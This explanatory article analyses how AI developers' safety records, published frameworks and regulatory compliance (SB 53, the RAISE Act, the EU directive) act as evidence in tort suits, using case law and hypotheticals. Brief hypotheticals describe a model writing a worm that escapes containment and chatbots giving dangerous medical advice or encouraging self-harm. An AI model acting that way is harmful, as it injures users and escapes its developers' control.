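# Does Documented Compliance Protect AI Developers from Liability or Expose Them to It?

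## How a safety record becomes evidence after an injury

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have been harmed sue whoever caused the harm. It applies by default to companies that build artificial intelligence, just as it does to carmakers and drug companies. In the United States, judges have made most of it case by case, and it differs somewhat from state to state.

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release, log things that go wrong, publish safety policies, and argue about all of this in memos and chat messages. After an injury, these records can help either side. A thorough test may persuade a jury that the developer was careful, but it may also prove that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*,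 warns that the prospect of liability may therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends largely on them to find those risks. Whether the warning is right depends on what an injured person has to prove and which documents become evidence.

### What the injured person must prove

The most general claim is negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person or firm would have taken. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), the plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

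Duty is usually easier to establish than breach. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, whether or not they are customers. The standard for breach is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and matching the rest of the industry is no excuse if the whole industry is too lax. But Choi does not think the law would expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Testing a model does not prove that the developer took reasonable care, because the test itself can be careless. In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical cases, researchers assessing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's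 containment and damages millions of machines.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A developer may answer that no extra safeguard would have prevented it. The injury must also be a foreseeable kind of result. Many AI companies openly acknowledge in their own publications that criminals could misuse their models, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect these statements to support a finding that the misuse was foreseeable.

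Finally, a negligence claim requires an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody has a negligence claim. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, while courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss and restrict claims for emotional distress alone. So an alarming test report does not by itself give anyone a negligence claim, but it becomes a legal risk to the developer once someone gets hurt.

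The other main route is products liability, which in principle concerns the product rather than its maker's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle's neck, and the seller is liable for it no matter how good its quality control was. A design defect affects every unit. In many states the plaintiff must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, while courts in some states also consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable dangers. If a chatbot's server accidentally ran without its safety filter, that would resemble a manufacturing defect, whereas the choice of filter would be a question of design.

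In practice the two routes have converged. Choi notes that reasonableness now governs most of products liability, so the developer's tests and deliberations matter there too. It is also unsettled whether an AI model is a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object. A year later a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app.

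A plaintiff who wins receives compensation. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant, and they require more than ordinary carelessness. California law, which matters because several leading developers have their headquarters there, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and its definition of malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Safety records matter under this standard because it is hard to prove that a firm consciously disregarded a danger without evidence that someone there had noticed it.

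### Which papers the plaintiff gets to see

Before suing, an injured person can read only what the developer has published, usually a safety framework and a system card. The framework describes how the developer will assess and manage severe risks from its models in general, and the system card reports on the tests, risks and safeguards of one model. Everything else, including raw test results, incident logs, drafts, minutes and messages between engineers, stays inside the company.

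Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. In federal court, a party may demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, as requests for legal advice are. Lawyers ask for whole categories of documents, send written questions, and examine employees under oath.

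Internal documents tend to be more damaging than public ones, partly because employees write them for each other. A company writes a system card for outside readers, probably with a lawyer's help. An engineer who messages a colleague that "someone is going to die because of this" may be exaggerating to get a bug fixed, but a jury will read the message knowing that someone has since died.

The rules of evidence also make a safety record easier for a plaintiff to use than for the developer. In federal court, a plaintiff can generally introduce what a company's employees wrote about their work, because the hearsay rule, which excludes many out-of-court statements, does not cover an opponent's own statements. A developer that offers the same record to prove that its contents are true has to find an exception, typically the one for records that a business keeps as a regular practice. Reports from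 a routine testing programme will often meet that condition, but a one-off memo praising the company's caution may not.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. Few of these documents therefore reach a jury, and a damaging one is more likely to increase a settlement than to decide a verdict.

### The records that the law now requires

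Until recently, American developers could largely decide how much to write down about catastrophic risks. California ended that with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version closely tracks the Californian law. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them.

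The legislators behind SB 53 had policy in mind more than lawsuits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks, so that later rules can rely less on guesswork. But juries can also use that evidence.

| Law | What large developers must write | Deadline for reporting an incident | Can injured people sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; regular summaries to the state of risks from the developer's own use of its models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No such right in the act; only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, up to $1 million per violation |
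| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a framework that describes the developer's methods "in detail" | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | The act creates no such right and says so; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act with its code of practice | Model evaluations, risk assessments, and incident reports with an analysis of the root cause | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No claim for damages in the act |

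Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois became the third state with a law of this type on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law will also require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York is preparing to enforce its own act, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

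Several details in these laws matter more to a future plaintiff than to a regulator. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), so a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages, but it must keep the full text for five years, and a plaintiff's lawyer will know that it exists. Incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but the act contains no rule to stop a plaintiff from asking the developer for its own copy.

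An incident report also helps establish when the developer knew about the incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If a second person suffers the same harm a month later, that date may be the most important fact in the case.

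None of the three state laws gives injured people a claim of their own. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, while California reserves the penalties to its Attorney General and lets certain employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Ordinary tort law still applies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve existing rights and remedies, and the New York act also preserves a developer's freedom to argue that someone else caused the harm, which suggests that its drafters expected damages suits. An injured New Yorker cannot sue merely because a framework is missing, but can sue for negligence and offer the framework, or the lack of one, as evidence, however much or little it proves.

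These laws also don't match the injuries that people have sued over so far. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A single user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot falls far below that threshold, though a single death does count as a reportable incident if it results from loss of control of a model. No frontier-AI statute in America therefore requires anyone to create most of the records that matter in a typical suit. For children, however, California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. It also lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy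 Regulation* (2026) found no other bill in that round with such a right.

The European rules cover smaller incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they must report within 10 days any serious incident involving even one death. The report must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures, and the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years. A candid root-cause analysis could give a plaintiff much of the evidence needed to prove causation. The European Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to begin in August 2026.

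### Europe's new route to compensation

The AI Act does not provide for damages, so an injured European has to seek compensation under other laws. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes one route much clearer. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers argued for decades over whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is supplied on a device or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

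Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which is relevant to claims about chatbots. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, although European courts have nothing as broad as American discovery.

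The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A model that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the old rules, at least until its developer substantially modifies it. Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, claimants there are worse off, because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on the old national statute, which the courts would read as far as possible in line with the new directive.

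### One test report in a lawsuit

A single document can be used in several ways, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before release in 200 long simulated conversations about medicines, and in 20 of them the model recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. Engineers add a filter, and the number falls to 6. A second filter reduces it to 2 but also blocks many harmless questions, so managers release the model with only the first filter. An engineer records all this in a four-page internal report. The company has promised in its published safety framework not to release any model that fails this test more than 2 percent of the time unless a safety committee approves in writing. The released model failed 3 percent of the time, and nobody sought the committee's approval. Some months later, a user follows the chatbot's advice and suffers liver failure.

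At the start, the user's lawyer has the chat log, the framework, and a line in the system card about testing for dangerous medical advice. If the judge allows the case to proceed, the lawyer gets the report through discovery.

The developer will want the jury to see the parts of the record that show it took care. Its staff looked for the problem before anyone was hurt and cut the failures by 70 percent. They also had a reason for leaving out the second filter, since a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions about medicines has drawbacks for patients too. All of this is relevant to whether the developer breached its duty of care, and without a written record the developer would have to rely on the memories of employees, some of whom will have left.

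The plaintiff can use the report to prove that managers knew the released version still failed in 6 of 200 conversations. The managers can then hardly call the injury unforeseeable, and the plaintiff may ask for punitive damages on the ground that they consciously disregarded the danger. The report also helps prove causation. The second filter stopped 4 of the 6 remaining failures, so if this user's conversation was typical of these failures, the filter would have had about a two-in-three chance of preventing the injury, which meets the more-likely-than-not standard. An expert for the developer would object that the numbers are small and that real users differ from simulated ones. In a products liability claim, the plaintiff can also present the second filter as the required alternative design, since the defendant had already built and tested it.

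In the third use, the plaintiff reads the report next to the framework and measures the developer's conduct against the framework as a promise. The developer set a limit of 2 percent, released at 3 percent, and skipped its own procedure for exceptions. Choi notes that a defendant can take on a special duty by assuming it, and the plaintiff might argue that the developer did so by publishing its promise. More modestly, the plaintiff might argue that the limit shows what the company itself thought reasonable. The developer can fairly reply that a firm that sets itself a stricter rule than the law requires should not end up worse off than a rival that promised nothing. Courts differ on how much weight to give a company's own rules. If the broken promise had concerned a catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons, California's Attorney General could also have sought a penalty under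 SB 53, whether or not anyone was injured.

The developer cannot choose among these uses. If it shows the jury that failures fell from 20 to 6, the plaintiff will ask about the remaining 6 failures.

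## What following the rules proves in court

Suppose the developer in that example had kept its promise, installed the second filter and cut the failure rate to 1 percent. It also followed industry guidance and broke no law, but a user still took the chatbot's advice and suffered liver failure. The developer's lawyers would raise a compliance defence, arguing that the company should not be liable, or should be less liable, because it followed the applicable rules or standards. American courts usually let a jury hear this argument, but it rarely wins the case outright. A plaintiff who can show that the company broke a safety law has a much stronger argument.

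### Breaking a safety law and obeying one

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish a failure of care. The law must be intended to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a statute that requires headlights at night. If a driver without lights hits someone, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that a careful driver would have switched them on, because the legislature has already decided that. The plaintiff still has to prove that the missing lights caused the crash. States differ in how firmly they apply the doctrine, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

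Some violations are not evidence of carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (New York, 1926), a man who practised medicine without a licence injured a patient. The state's highest court did not let the jury infer negligence from the missing licence, because it found no logical connection between the breach of the statute and the alleged carelessness. Similarly, a developer that published its safety framework three weeks late would have broken California's SB 53, but the delay would be unlikely to explain why its model gave someone dangerous advice. Courts also excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the same court excused pedestrians who had walked on the wrong side of a road, because traffic was much heavier on the other side and obeying the rule would have been more dangerous.

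Obeying a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions, according to section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. They bind nobody until a court adopts them, but courts often do. Under this rule, a motorist who drives at the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent. Hurwitz and Lu describe such laws as a floor for reasonable conduct and warn AI companies that standards only rarely shield them from liability.

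Section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability applies the same idea to claims about designs and warnings. A product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the law aims to reduce. If the product complies, the jury may consider that but can still find a defect. Compliance can protect a company more where a statute creates a presumption in favor of those who comply, or where federal law preempts the state claim.

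This asymmetry applies to laws, but most documents called AI standards are voluntary, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Following or ignoring a voluntary standard is evidence of whether a developer was careful, but it doesn't settle the question. However, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

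### Why common practice is no excuse

The leading case on industry custom involved two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928. At 10 p.m. on 8 March, the weather bureau in Arlington broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug had a working radio. The tugs passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight that night in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast.

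In *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a federal appeals court ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent. But he wrote that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. The ruling was about whether ships were fit for a voyage, but courts have cited it in negligence cases ever since.

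The facts were less extreme than that famous sentence suggests. In the passage on custom, reprinted in Whitney's *Economics 319*, Hand notes that one towing company supplied radios while the others left them to their crews. The industry therefore had no settled practice for the court to overrule. Hand also relied on what other captains had done that day. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, and those of their captains who testified had received the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse, and the captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have put in too if he had received it. What others do may therefore help a plaintiff more than a defendant. If an AI developer lacks a cheap, effective filter that even one rival has, the plaintiff can use the rival's filter to show that the precaution was practical.

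*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law. A jury could indeed treat NIST's framework as a description of reasonable practice before any legislature makes it compulsory. But by the same reasoning, a developer that only follows the framework may not have done enough. Hurwitz and Lu add that industry custom deserves weight largely because it reflects lessons from experience, and AI is so new that there has been little time to learn them.

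Medicine is the main exception to Hand's approach. Courts generally judge doctors by the accepted practice of their profession, so a doctor who followed it has a strong defence. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI engineers will get the same treatment, because they do not belong to a licensed profession that can discipline its own members.

### What 107 cases can show

To see how these doctrines work in practice, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", the names of standards bodies, and discussions of safer alternative designs that also mentioned standards. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases in which a standard mattered to the court's reasoning. Most of the cases they discuss concern physical products and equipment, such as ladders, forklifts and power lines.

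The researchers summarised the cases and outlined the argument, then gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked it to look for further patterns and draft both the survey and the discussion of AI liability. They asked it whether it was making anything up, told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example, and then revised the draft themselves. Some errors survived in the published article, including a footnote that cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which merges two unrelated cases that the article cites correctly elsewhere. Cases from the survey therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

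Their main finding is that following a standard almost never decides a case, and departing from one rarely does by itself. *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, a maritime suit against a Michigan electricity company, shows that a rule's legal weight depends on its source. The judge treated the industry's electrical code and the company's internal standards only as evidence of what care required. The company's failure to meet a condition of its Army Corps of Engineers permit, unlike its departures from the code and internal standards, supported a finding of negligence per se.

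Courts also ask whether a standard applies to the defendant. A federal judge in Wisconsin refused to let an expert use workplace safety rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules bind employers. AI developers and the businesses that deploy their models will probably have the same dispute over which guidance applies to whom. The effect of a standard's date depends on what the standard is supposed to prove. Mississippi's Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what an industry knew in 1974, but a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible.

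Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties fight over whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. Judges worry that jurors will mistake an official-looking document for the law. They also check whether expert witnesses have used a standard properly, and one judge excluded an expert who had listed several standards in a report without applying them.

Many AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, describe how a company should manage risk and say little about how safe the product must be. A carmaker can test a seat belt against a technical standard, but a developer that claims to have followed ISO/IEC 42001 has to prove it with audit trails, minutes and risk assessments. Hurwitz and Lu expect this to increase the burden of discovery. The plaintiff will read the same documents for signs that the process failed or never covered the danger in question.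 In their example, a company had a governance process that did not address self-harm among the teenagers who used its companion app.

The survey cannot show how often a compliance defense succeeds. The 107 cases are not a random sample, and Hurwitz and Lu do not count how many went each way. They searched for disputes about standards, so they would miss cases where nobody sued because compliance was so convincing, or where the defendant settled because its violation was obvious. Many of the decisions concern evidence or pre-trial motions and do not show what a jury eventually decided. Hurwitz and Lu recommend treating the cases as a source of recurring questions, but their abstract goes further and says that tort law "consistently" resists treating standards as decisive. That broader claim is probably right, but its support comes mainly from the Restatements and decades of earlier decisions.

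### Pennsylvania and California disagree about products

In a products liability claim, a company may not be allowed to tell the jury that it followed the rules. Michael Sullivan was badly hurt at work when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed. He argued that the design was defective because a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer, Werner, had an expert ready to testify that the design met federal workplace rules and a national industry standard, but the trial judge excluded this evidence. Werner's lawyers had to cover the scaffold's certification stickers when the jurors asked to inspect it. The jurors also asked whether the federal safety agency inspects every product, and the judge told them to disregard the agency. They awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

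*Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023) upheld the verdict. Sullivan had dropped his negligence claim and kept only strict liability, which in Pennsylvania can apply even if the seller took "all possible care". Justice Sallie Mundy reasoned that proof of compliance concerns what the manufacturer did and what a standards body would think of the product, and so distracts jurors from the product itself. But the features that made the scaffold compliant were presumably admissible. Under this approach, a chatbot developer could still tell a jury that its model gave dangerous advice in 2 of 200 test conversations, but not that this result satisfied an industry standard.

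Hurwitz and Lu present this as the holding of Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, but only three of the six justices joined the opinion. A fourth, Donohue (2023), concurred only in the result and, according to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, thought the record inadequate to settle the legal question. Todd (2023) opposed the blanket exclusion in a dissent that one colleague joined. The rule dates from a 1987 decision and remains in force, though its future is uncertain. Werner told the court that at least 45 states and the District of Columbia admit evidence of compliance.

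California's courts are more willing to let the jury hear such evidence. William Kim lost control of a 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road, went over an embankment and became quadriplegic. He and his wife argued that the truck was defective because electronic stability control was only an option. Their expert said including it would cost $300 to $350 per truck, and a Toyota manager testified that one of the company's engineers had recommended making it standard. The jury also heard that no competitor offered it on a 2005 pickup, even as an option, and Toyota won the case.

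Justice Leondra Kruger's opinion in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018) held that jurors may hear about industry custom for some purposes. A manufacturer cannot use custom to argue that it acted reasonably and so should not be liable, because every pickup on the market might be defective. But custom may help the jury judge whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what buyers would have given up. Under the opinion, trial judges should ask whether competitors' choices reflect genuine research and experience in balancing safety against cost and usefulness. If every AI developer left out a safeguard in a rush to release first, that custom would probably fail this test.

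Two judges agreed with the result but worried about how juries would use evidence of industry custom. Justice Dato, writing for both, compared it to telling jurors that a product had won a J.D. Power award without explaining the criteria. They thought the trial judge should have instructed the jury on the limits of the evidence. Plaintiffs can also use custom, as the Kims did when they pointed out that manufacturers had made stability control standard on SUVs.

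### Compliance and punitive damages

Compliance tends to help a company more against punitive damages than against liability for negligence. A jury deciding negligence asks whether a reasonable company would have done more, so a company can be liable even if it sincerely believed that it did enough. Punitive damages depend much more on what people at the company knew and how they responded. Following a recognised standard suggests that managers thought the product was acceptably safe, even if the standard turns out to have been too weak. California also requires stronger proof for punitive damages, which helps the company because it only has to raise enough doubt about its state of mind.

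Hurwitz and Lu conclude that courts generally reject punitive damages when the defendant complied with standards. They cite only three decisions, but all three are consistent with that conclusion. In 2015 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim for punitive damages against the maker of a forklift that met industry and workplace standards. Missouri's Supreme Court refused to let a jury consider punitive damages against an electricity cooperative that had taken legal advice and learned that no statute required the markings at issue. In the third case, a federal appeals court counted compliance as one factor against punitive damages. Other courts have let a company's failure to follow known safety guidance count in favour of them.

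Following a standard protects a company much less if the company knew about a danger the standard did not cover. Suppose a developer followed NIST's framework in full, and its own tests then showed that the model encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves. The developer's certificates and checklists would do little to show that managers were unaware of the problem or had taken it seriously.

The standard also has to be about safety. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge let Tesla refer to SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts automated driving systems into levels. Tesla wanted to show that its system belonged to a level at which the driver must supervise constantly. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million, including about $200 million in punitive damages. SAE J3016 defines the levels but does not set safety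 requirements, so belonging to a level was weak evidence that Tesla had taken enough care.

### When a company breaks its own rules

A company's own policies can serve as a benchmark for its conduct, especially where outside standards are few. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects plaintiffs to quote developers' internal policies and public statements as evidence of what reasonable care required, or as duties the company imposed on itself. Och, a defence lawyer, still advises companies to adopt AI policies, but realistic ones that match their practice.

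A Massachusetts case shows how a company's breach of an internal rule can become evidence against it. A truck belonging to the Angelo Todesca Corporation reversed over a police officer at a roadworks site and killed him. The truck was missing its reversing alarm, which the company's safety manual required but no statute did. In 2006 the state's highest court upheld the company's conviction for vehicular homicide and treated the company's breach of its own policy as evidence of negligence. The breach was plainly connected to the death, because the alarm was meant to warn people behind the truck.

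The same test is useful for a published safety framework. If a developer promises to test for dangerous medical advice, skips the test, and then releases a model whose advice poisons someone, a plaintiff can argue that the company had identified the precaution and failed to take it. Missing a deadline to update the framework would prove much less. A jury can also compare a company's conduct with a specific limit, such as 2 percent, but not with a pledge to "prioritise safety".

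It is harder to argue that the developer took on a new legal duty by publishing its framework. Hurwitz and Lu report that in voluntary undertaking cases, courts usually want proof that somebody relied on the undertaking or that it increased the risk. Few chatbot users have read a safety framework, so few could have relied on one. In litigation against the seed company Syngenta, a federal judge in Kansas refused to find that the company had taken on such a duty through its alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy, although that case involved only financial losses.

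A large developer that breaks its own framework also violates SB 53, so a plaintiff could try to use the breach for negligence per se. In California that doctrine creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. To get the presumption, the plaintiff would have to show that the injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. The argument would be plausible if a developer skipped a promised biosecurity test and its model then helped someone release a pathogen that killed hundreds of people. It would be weak for a single user's suicide, which falls outside the catastrophic risks that SB 53 mainly addresses. Even in the pathogen case, a court might give the violation less weight because the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General and let each developer write its own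 rules.

A developer that violates its own framework may also face a claim for misrepresentation, but only if it said something false. A company that sincerely promises to run a test and later fails to do so has broken a promise but has not misstated a fact. It makes a false statement if its system card then reports that it ran the test. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Maryland case in which the judge let an expert testify that a company had advertised compliance with a technical standard without testing for it, and considered this relevant to both negligence and warranty. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. For ordinary misrepresentation, an injured person must usually also prove that they relied on the false statement. That might be possible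 for a hospital that studied the system card before buying access to the model, but it will be difficult for most individual users.

### The European rule

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also gives more weight to breaking the rules than to following them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release, and relevant product safety requirements. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a judge might keep safety standards from the jury in a design-defect case.

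Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The manufacturer may try to rebut this presumption. Compliance creates no matching presumption that a product is safe. Under the AI Act, companies that follow officially recognised technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act itself, but a model could satisfy the Act and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is also unclear how many of the Act's duties for general-purpose models count as product safety requirements, since several concern documentation.

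Article 11(1)(d) gives manufacturers one real, but narrow, compliance defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the product's defect. Suppose a country required every chatbot to give users in crisis a particular telephone number, and that number was wrong. A developer that supplied it could invoke the defence. But the defence would not cover a chatbot that met every legal requirement and also encouraged a user's delusions, because no law required the developer to build it that way.

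## When a statute turns compliance into protection

The European defence covers only defects that the law forced on the manufacturer. American legislatures have sometimes been more generous and protected companies simply because they followed the rules. The weakest such protection is a rebuttable presumption, which favours the company until the plaintiff produces enough evidence to overcome it. An affirmative defence defeats the claim outright, but the company has to prove that it met the statute's conditions. Under conclusive immunity, a company that meets the conditions wins even if the rules were plainly too weak. Preemption is the strongest, because federal law displaces the state's tort law and the state cannot restore it.

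This ranking describes how hard each protection is to overcome. A protection's value to a company also depends on which claims it covers, and the AI measures proposed so far leave out most of the injuries people have sued over.

### Cars, drugs and medical devices

Under section 82.008 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, manufacturers in general are presumed not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard, as long as the standard governed the risk that caused the injury. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's assessment of the standard.

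In *Toyota v. Reavis*, a car hit a Dallas family's Lexus from behind in 2016. The front seats collapsed backwards, and the two children behind them suffered serious head injuries. Toyota relied on the seats' compliance with the federal standard for seat strength, but a jury awarded the family $242 million in 2018. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2021, but the presumption had not spared Toyota a jury trial and an appeal.

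The presumption applies only when the federal standard governs the risk that caused the harm. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), a driver died after her airbag failed to inflate, and Kia argued that the car met the federal standard for protecting people in a crash. The Texas Supreme Court held that the standard did not govern the risk at issue, a faulty electrical connection. By the same logic, a developer whose model had passed a compulsory test for biological weapons risk would get no presumption if the model's responses encouraged someone's suicide. This is hypothetical for now, because the federal government has no mandatory safety standard for AI models, and NIST's voluntary framework does not qualify.

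Ohio's data-breach law gives a company that loses customers' data an affirmative defence to tort claims if it proves that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The customer cannot defeat the defence by showing that the framework was too weak, though a Texas plaintiff may do so when a defendant relies on a federal safety standard. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* compares similar laws in several states. Tennessee rules out class actions unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, while Connecticut allows tort claims but generally bars punitive damages.

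Michigan went further for medicines. Under a 1995 law, a drug maker was not liable if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and the company sold it in line with that approval. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), people who had taken the diet drugs known as fen-phen argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed its power to a federal agency. Michigan's Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the FDA made its decisions for its own purposes and the legislature had merely attached a consequence to them. The legislature repealed this protection in 2023, effective February 2024. Drug makers there can still use a general presumption for products that complied with government standards, so the repeal moved them from near the top of the ranking to the bottom.

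A state legislature cannot repeal protection that comes from federal preemption. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the device after its most demanding review, which averaged about 1,200 hours per application. A federal statute forbids states to impose requirements on such devices that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that these "requirements" include the duties that tort law imposes. Patients may still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules, so a record showing that it departed from the approved design can allow a claim to proceed.

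Preemption can also apply where Congress seems to have ruled it out. Alexis Geier sued Honda after crashing a 1987 Accord that had no driver's airbag. The federal standard at the time deliberately let carmakers choose among restraints so that they could phase in new ones gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a tort duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan. It ruled for Honda even though the statute said that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

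In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a drug company even though the FDA had approved its drug's label. Diana Levine's forearm had to be amputated after a clinic injected her with the company's anti-nausea drug. Federal rules let the company strengthen a warning without waiting for FDA permission, so it could have obeyed both the FDA and Vermont's tort law. The court said federal law would preempt a claim like Levine's only if there was "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

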